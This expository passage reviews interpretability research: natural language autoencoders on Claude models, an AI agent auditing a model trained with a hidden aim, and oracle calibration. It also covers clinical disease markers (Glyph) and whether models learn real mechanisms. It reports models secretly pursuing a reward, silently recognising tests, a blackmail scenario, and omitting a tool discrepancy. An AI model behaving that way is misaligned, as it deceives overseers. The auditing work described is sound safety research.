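The team repeated the couplet study on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break after "grab it", the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this plan affected the second line, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation at the line break.

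When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Entirely replacing the activation with one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where the original study had located the planning.

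Adding a direction derived from the word "mouse" might make a model more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction, even though the edit did not name any odd number. But the effect was fragile and did not appear with the public version of the model.

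The NLA was most useful when nobody had a theory to test. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, and changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the reply's language long before the reply began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

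The model seemed to be looking for signs of the user's "real" language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and then found such examples in the training data. Retraining the model without these examples would be the conclusive test, but finding them is already good evidence, because the descriptions led to a specific prediction about data the NLA had no access to.

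### The audit without training data

The team had an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit the model for its hidden aim. The agent did not know about the original exercise. The team trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents. The agent could talk to the model and use whichever tools the researchers allowed in each run.

Without access to the training data, agents with the NLA found the aim in 12 to 15 per cent of runs, according to Anthropic's summary. Agents without the NLA did so in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA throughout the response and found descriptions of the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected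 the habits. The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the habits themselves.

The NLA also helped when agents could search all the training data. It added nothing when they could search only the part containing the invented documents, because a search for "reward model" found the fictitious paper almost immediately.

A success rate of 15 per cent is low, but an auditor can repeat the investigation. Ten independent runs would have about an 80 per cent chance (1 − 0.85¹⁰) of including at least one success, though the auditor would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones.

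The test also favoured the NLA in some ways. The researchers placed it just before the model's midpoint because an earlier study had found a feature for reward model bias there. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The verbaliser also began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights had already been trained on the invented documents, an advantage the sparse autoencoder lacked. A mention of reward models might therefore have come from the verbaliser's weights rather than the activation it was describing. This matters little for discovering what the audited model had learned, since the copy could only have learned it from the same training, but it makes it harder to conclude that the model was using this knowledge at that moment.

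Other methods can also find traces of the aim. *Diff Mining* compares a model's scores for possible next tokens with those of the model before its special training. The method found several biases, including the one about colour words in Spanish, and its top tokens included "AI", which hints at the common theme.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from audits of models with planted aims can vary a lot with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether they apply to behaviour nobody planted. Denamganaï cites a test on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, in which well-designed questioning did better than tools that read activations, including oracles.

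### Right about the topic, wrong about the details

NLA descriptions often include details that are not in the text. For example, the NLA quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" for the couplet, and named a specific source for a text about Korean historical records, but neither appeared in the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about details, and that claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

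Denamganaï's experiments, which used an open NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, suggest why. The reconstructor stood in for a human reader. It rebuilt an activation from each candidate description, and the chosen description was the one whose rebuilt activation was closest in direction to the real one. This gives the NLA an advantage it would not have with a human reader, who never sees the real activation.

Across 40 conversations, the NLA's descriptions won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Denamganaï then had another language model change a single claim in the description, such as by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original won only 60.2 per cent of comparisons with these altered versions, and chance would give 50 per cent. With just 35 conversations, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 47 to 73 per cent, so the NLA may have done no better than chance.

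Geometry explains much of this. The rebuilt activation was already about 22 degrees away from the real one. Changing one word to make a claim false moved it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error, so the error rose only to about √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees on average, about 30 times as much as the false claim did. The loss therefore rewards a verbaliser much more for choosing the right words than for getting each fact right.

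The experiment covers one small model and treats the NLA's own description as the true one. Such descriptions often contain errors, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims, which would pull the result towards 50 per cent. The experiment also tested only claims about the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it.

A study by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï reviews, supports the same conclusion. They trained two NLAs on the same model, starting one from deliberately implausible descriptions. The two recovered almost the same share of variance, 0.68 and 0.70, but a language model judged 0.7 per cent of claims plausible for the NLA that started from implausible descriptions and 7.6 per cent for the other. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true.

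### Blind spots and misplaced confidence

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on a model's activations made it worse at reading that model. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained a separate oracle on each version. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time. Oracles trained on versions hiding a different word named it 71 per cent of the time, and those trained on a version hiding the same word did so only 35 per cent of the time.

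A probe could still read the word from the oracle's activations. Undoing the oracle's special training in some of its middle layers made the word more likely to appear in its answers, so the information was present in the oracle but missing from its output. A plausible explanation is that the secret left the same trace in every training example and did not help to answer any of the questions, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The effect was smaller when the models had learned to refuse questions about their secret, because every oracle performed poorly on those models. This failure is not inevitable, since the NLA in the hidden-aim audit was trained on the audited model's activations and its output still mentioned that model's aim.

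An unreliable oracle would be safer to use if users could tell when its answers were likely to be wrong. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether this is possible, using 20 secret words and 6,000 samples per method on each of four oracles. The confidence measures they compared included asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100, asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared, and having the oracle score each of the 20 possible words. The AUC here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

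| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 41% | 23% | 22% | 43% |
| Accuracy, choosing from 20 words | 65% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| AUC, stated number | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| AUC, agreement over 20 answers | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| AUC, choosing from 20 words | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence numbers were useless. The Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6 oracle was on average more confident when it was wrong. Choosing from a list worked best, partly because free answers were often generic words like "secret" or "password". But an auditor looking for an unknown aim has no such list, so repeated sampling is the better option. Sampling can't expose a consistent error, such as a blind spot that produces the same wrong word every time.

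### Proposed remedies

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) separate reading an activation from answering questions about it. One model tries to reconstruct the original text from the activation, and another answers questions using only that reconstruction, which a person can inspect. They train the first model to produce reconstructions that preserve the original's gist, details, names and numbers.

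On one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, earlier methods invented a patient's name 87 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for this method. But it found the right name only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 1 to 9 per cent for the others, and it identified the patient's sex no more often than a model with no information about the patient. It mostly left details out where the earlier methods gave false ones, which is an improvement for an auditor. However, the method is designed to recover the text the model was reading, which does not contain a concealed aim.

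Denamganaï suggests training NLAs directly to distinguish true descriptions from alternatives that contain one false claim. This requires knowing which descriptions of a model's inner workings are true, which is again the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers could get around this by creating the inner state themselves, steering a model's activations in a known direction while leaving the conversation unchanged. They could then test whether a tool reports the difference, which no one could detect better than chance from the conversation alone.

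### One moment in one run

An NLA description is a local explanation in terms of the model's internals. It describes one activation, at one layer and one position in one text, though it may read like a statement about the model's character. A claim that a model has a certain aim covers all the model's uses, so supporting it requires many descriptions from different prompts, as well as other kinds of evidence.

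Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 treats a task as a test without saying so. They described 50 random positions in each response and counted the response if any description referred to a test. By this measure, the model recognised a test on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations. Nobody can check these figures directly, so the researchers looked at how they changed under different conditions. The figures tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and rose when they steered the model's activations towards the idea of being tested. These results support comparisons between conditions, but they do not show that 26 per cent is the true rate.

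A sample of fifty positions can also miss short passages in a long response. In one safety test, where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, its responses openly mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the NLA descriptions did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the sample mostly missed the passages where the suspicion appeared. The NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token response would take about five million tokens, and the researchers consider it impractical to do this for longer responses.

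The researchers therefore use NLAs mainly to suggest explanations, which they check by other means. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to do a sum whose answer was 491, using a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. Some NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the position where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph supported a more innocent explanation, that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and its final answer drew more strongly on that result than on the tool's.

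## Disease markers in a clinical model

The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts to learn about chess, and medical researchers hope to learn about disease in a similar way. A model trained on thousands of patients may respond to signs of future illness that no doctor has described. Researchers can check such a sign by seeing whether patients who have it later fall ill.

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a system for finding these signs. They used the records of 41,628 patients who had received an abdominal CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray.

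### From hospital records to learned features

Glyph starts from three models. Merlin turns a CT scan into 2,048 numbers, a text model turns the radiologist's written findings into 4,096, and a third model turns the past year's laboratory results into 768.

The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each set of numbers, with 40 features active at a time from a dictionary of 8,192. Each autoencoder also had to reconstruct the numbers reasonably well using only its first 128, 512 or 2,048 features, which pushes broad concepts to the front of the dictionary and finer ones to the back. Many entries were unused, leaving 4,285 features in all.

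For scans, the features predicted later diagnoses as well as the original numbers did, with an average AUC of 0.73. They predicted less well for laboratory results, where the AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.71, and for reports, where it fell from 0.72 to 0.63.

The team then chose 141 diagnoses, mostly those that the three models' outputs predicted best. A scan counted as a case if the patient first received the diagnosis one to four years later. It counted as a control if the patient had at least four years of follow-up and never received the diagnosis.

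### Testing 604,185 pairs

For each feature and diagnosis, the researchers fitted

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βc

where *p* is the probability of the diagnosis and *c* is the feature's activity, measured in standard deviations. The odds ratio, e^β, is the factor by which the odds of the diagnosis rise when *c* goes up by 1. If the odds ratio is 2.45, a rise of two standard deviations multiplies the odds by 2.45², or about 6. That would take a risk of 0.2 per cent to about 1.2 per cent.

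There are 4,285 × 141 = 604,185 pairs. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, about 30,000 of them would look significant even if no feature predicted anything. The researchers therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 604,185 ≈ 8.28 × 10⁻⁸

If the p-values are accurate, this limits the chance of even one false positive among all the tests to 5 per cent. The researchers also required an odds ratio above 1, to keep only signs of higher risk.

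| | Reports | Scans | Laboratory results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 3,315 | 343 | 627 | 4,285 |
| Pairs tested | 467,415 | 48,363 | 88,407 | 604,185 |
| Significant associations | 858 | 2,251 | 1,354 | 4,463 |

The 4,463 associations involve 397 features, which Holland and colleagues call concepts. The associations are not all separate discoveries, because several diagnoses overlap, such as kidney failure and dialysis, and at least seven concepts involve low levels of albumin, a blood protein.

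### From a radiologist's words to liver cancer

One of the concepts, R85, comes from the radiologists' reports. To name it, a language model compared 20 reports in which R85 was highly active with 20 in which it was almost inactive. The model identified two features that set the first group apart, a scarred (cirrhotic) liver and varices, which are swollen veins that often accompany cirrhosis.

The researchers checked each label by giving the language model 40 new patients in random order and asking it to pick out the 20 with high activity. They accepted a label if at least 75 per cent of the answers were correct, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. Labels were acceptable for 88.6 per cent of the report concepts but only 52.5 per cent of the scan concepts. The language model labelled scan concepts from the accompanying reports, so it was unlikely to name a pattern that radiologists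 don't write about.

R85 predicted 39 of the 141 diagnoses, including liver cancer. Doctors already know that cirrhosis can lead to liver cancer, so this result tests the method rather than adding to medical knowledge.

| R85 and liver cancer | Discovery | Internal test | Community hospital | Mayo Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans that qualified | 7,362 | 2,454 | 2,585 | 6,263 |
| Followed by liver cancer | 29 | 4 | 6 | 27 |
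| Odds ratio | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.73 | 1.64 |
| Odds ratio after adjustment | 4.07 | 2.13 | 1.79 | 1.68 |

The odds ratio is above 1 in all four groups, but the numbers of cancers are small. For the internal test, Holland and colleagues report a p-value of about one in eight million from four scans. This p-value is unreliable because their formula assumes a large sample and treats every scan as independent, although some patients had several. The 27 cases at the Mayo Clinic are much better evidence.

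A heat map of one patient's scan might have highlighted the liver, but it would not have named the pattern or measured it in other patients. A single patient also cannot show whether people with the pattern get cancer more often. Nobody had to specify the pattern in advance. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar search on photographs, but only by rediscovering known patterns, such as the markings that distinguish butterfly subspecies.

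The concepts can also help explain a single prediction. For one 61-year-old man with a predicted 75 per cent risk of chronic kidney disease, a concept for moderate to severe hardening of the arteries contributed most to the prediction. His activity on that concept was in the top 0.1 per cent of test patients.

### Adjusting for confounders

A marker can predict a disease without causing it. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have cirrhosis, and half of those also have ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen. Another 500 patients have ascites for other reasons. Liver cancer later develops in 4 per cent of patients with cirrhosis and 0.2 per cent of the rest, whether or not they have ascites.

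Then 21 of the 1,000 patients with ascites get cancer (2.1 per cent), compared with 37 of the 9,000 without it (0.4 per cent). Ascites seems to raise the risk fivefold, but the difference disappears among patients with cirrhosis. Cirrhosis is a confounder because it affects both the marker and the outcome.

Holland and colleagues adjusted for many possible confounders at once with a method called double machine learning. It assumes that

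log(p / (1 − p)) = θT + r(W)

where *T* is the concept's activity, *W* stands for the confounders and *r* can be any function of them. The method has three steps:

1. Train decision trees to estimate r(W), and others to predict *T* from *W*.
2. Subtract the predicted activity from the real one. This leaves the part of *T* that the confounders don't account for.
3. Choose θ so that the remaining errors in predicting the disease no longer vary with that part.

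The adjusted odds ratio is e^θ. The confounders were age, sex, race, body mass index, alcohol, smoking and up to ten other concepts that predicted the same diagnosis.

Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8 per cent) remained. A scan concept for ascites had ten associations with liver disease, of which one remained, compared with six of nine for R85. A doctor would expect this difference, since ascites is a less specific sign of liver disease.

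The result depends on which confounders are included. The researchers left out any concept whose correlation with the one they were testing was 0.35 or more, since it might be another name for the tested concept or one of its consequences. They chose this cut-off by inspection and acknowledge that the results are sensitive to it. For example, the cut-off excluded liver damage when they tested a concept for an enlarged spleen, and that concept remained associated with liver cancer. The association weakened when they adjusted for cirrhosis in a separate analysis.

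Adjustment also can't correct for treatments that the records leave out. High LDL cholesterol is an established cause of heart disease, but the concepts for abnormal cholesterol were not major markers of it. Holland and colleagues suggest that many patients were taking statins. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data arose similarly, because good treatment hid the danger. Glyph keeps only signs of higher risk, so it would have discarded that rule.

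### Replication in other hospitals

The researchers applied the same models and autoencoders, without retraining, to three groups of patients not used in the discovery. For these tests they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no greater than 0.05 × (its rank)/*m*. It accepts that result and all those before it, so that on average no more than about 5 per cent of the accepted results are false.

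| | Patients | Associations tested | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test (same hospital) | 3,667 | 4,463 | 69.3% |
| Community hospital | 17,224 | 4,463 | 74.3% |
| Mayo Clinic | 6,085 | 3,109 | 54.7% |

The Mayo figure covers only reports and scans because most patients there had no laboratory results on record. In the internal test, the procedure accepted p-values up to about 0.035. An association due purely to chance would pass in the right direction less than 2 per cent of the time, so most of the associations are probably real patterns in the records.

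These associations may not all reflect disease, because the outcomes are diagnostic codes. At the Mayo Clinic, only 4 qualifying scans preceded a first code for stage 3 chronic kidney disease, while 120 preceded one for stage 4, which is more severe. At the community hospital, there were 386 for stage 3 and 191 for stage 4. The hospitals most likely record kidney disease differently. A concept for cancer that has spread had 32 significant associations. About 80 per cent of these reproduced in the internal test and at the community hospital, but none did at the Mayo Clinic. Holland and colleagues also attribute this difference to coding. If a disease is coded late, it can look like a future disease when the patient already had it at the time of the scan.

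The patients who qualified may be unusual too. At the community hospital, about nine in ten scans counted as neither a case nor a control for liver cancer, probably because most patients lacked four years of follow-up. Everyone in the study had also needed an abdominal scan, so the markers may work less well in healthier people.

### A pattern without a name

The best candidate for a new discovery is I87, a scan concept that predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses. Between 76 and 97 per cent of these associations were replicated in each of the other groups, and 52 remained after adjustment.

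Nobody knows what I87 detects. It often occurs in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but the associations persisted when the researchers accounted for this and several liver conditions. In 15 scans, they blanked out small cubes of tissue and measured how far I87's activity fell. The activity depended on the liver, the spleen, the upper intestine and nearby veins.

Holland and colleagues suggest that I87 may be a previously unrecognised sign of disease that Merlin has learned. But since it predicts two-thirds of all the diagnoses, it might simply measure how ill someone is. I87 has examples but no definition, like the chess concept behind the bishop move.

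The language model also failed to label I76, a scan concept that predicted sepsis, but radiologists could interpret it by looking at the example scans. These showed badly swollen loops of bowel filled with fluid. Earlier research had linked bowel obstruction to bacteria escaping from the gut, so the association made medical sense.

### Comparison with published markers

To test whether the concepts add to existing knowledge, the researchers had an AI agent search 342,647 papers on 21 of the outcomes. They could reconstruct 411 published markers, such as low albumin, from their own data. For each outcome, they used the discovery data to pick ten Glyph concepts and up to ten of the strongest published markers.

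In new patients, 64.8 per cent of the Glyph associations replicated, compared with 41.2 per cent of the published ones. Adding the ten concepts to a predictor that already used all the published markers raised the average AUC from 0.749 to 0.774. The gain was larger for sepsis (0.673 to 0.706), but there was no gain for dementia.

The gain in AUC is modest but useful. The comparison of replication rates is less fair, because the ten concepts came from a pool of hundreds or thousands, while the ten published markers came from about 20 per outcome. Ordinary diagnostic codes matched to the Glyph concepts replicated 54.8 per cent of the time, and the difference from the Glyph concepts' rate could be due to chance (p = 0.062).

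The search also can't show that an association is new. It kept only papers that had appeared in a leading journal or had at least 50 citations, so a marker missing from the list may still have been reported elsewhere.

### Does a model's knowledge describe the world?

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, object that interpretability research is about the model, not the world. A model trained only to predict may never learn the mechanisms that produced its data, so there may be none to extract. They cite studies of models trained on single-cell data, whose circuits reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control others.

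In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect).

The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is

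F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where *G* is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and *r* is the distance between them. The transformer's predictions were poor. The team used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind them, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not involve distance at all. When the team gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

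A model can predict the rest of an orbit without representing forces, just as Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The false laws came from the transformer after further training, so they show how it generalises but don't directly reveal its internals. Still, someone who hoped to discover gravity by studying this model would probably have failed.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of numbers, initially random, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. A probe could recover the coordinates from these lists only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Liu and colleagues made three changes:

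- They gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers.
- They added noise to the training data, so that small errors would not build up.
- They limited how far back the model could look.

The new model fitted ellipses, as Kepler had, when it had a long memory, and represented Newton's forces when it had a short one. So a model trained to predict can learn the real mechanism, but accurate predictions don't guarantee that it has. The researchers also knew which law they were looking for, while a scientist studying an unknown disease would not know what to look for.

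Glyph answers this objection well by pointing out that replication tests the finding itself. R85's activity is a measurement and the later diagnosis is in the patient's record, so if the two are also correlated at other hospitals, it doesn't matter whether Merlin or the text model understands disease. The false laws of gravity would have failed such a test, because each new sample produced a different law.

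But replication can confirm only an association. Kepler's ellipses would also pass a replication test, though they don't explain why planets move as they do. The asthma rule would probably hold in any hospital that sends asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care. To learn whether a marker causes a disease, or whether treating it would help, researchers need experiments or detailed knowledge of the biology.

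Baxter and Germani (2026) argue in *Foundational values for foundation models* that an explanation is more likely to reflect the disease if several independent models lead to it. Glyph used the same scan model and autoencoder at every hospital, and an autoencoder trained twice on the same data can learn largely different features each time. It would be worth checking whether I87 also appears in another model.

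### Proteins and Alzheimer's disease

Researchers have applied similar methods to models of proteins, where most published features correspond to known biology. Posner and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders trained on one such model, ESM-2, recovered binding sites and common structural patterns. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses 16,384 features of a newer model to predict what enzymes do. GPT-5 labeled 2,984 of these features as binding sites for other molecules.

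Matches with known biology support these features but are not new findings. The labels may also be wrong. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a label can sound coherent and still be false. For example, it may describe a pattern at one end of a protein when the feature also occurs at the other end. The paper's method turns each label into a testable prediction.

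The startup Goodfire studied Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente that detects Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's *Interpretability for Alzheimer's Detection* reports that the length of these fragments is a novel class of marker for the disease, and the finding does seem to be new. The fragments reflect how cells package their DNA and how they die, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Prima Mente unlocks early stage Alzheimer's diagnostics with epigenome model*.

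Goodfire then trained a simple classifier on fragment lengths alone, and it reached an AUC of 0.78. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* adds that the classifier also works on an independent group of patients, and calls the result the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. So far the evidence comes from the company's own pilot study. Other laboratories can test the claim without Pleiades because they only need to measure DNA fragment lengths, whereas to test I87 they would need Merlin and Glyph's autoencoder.
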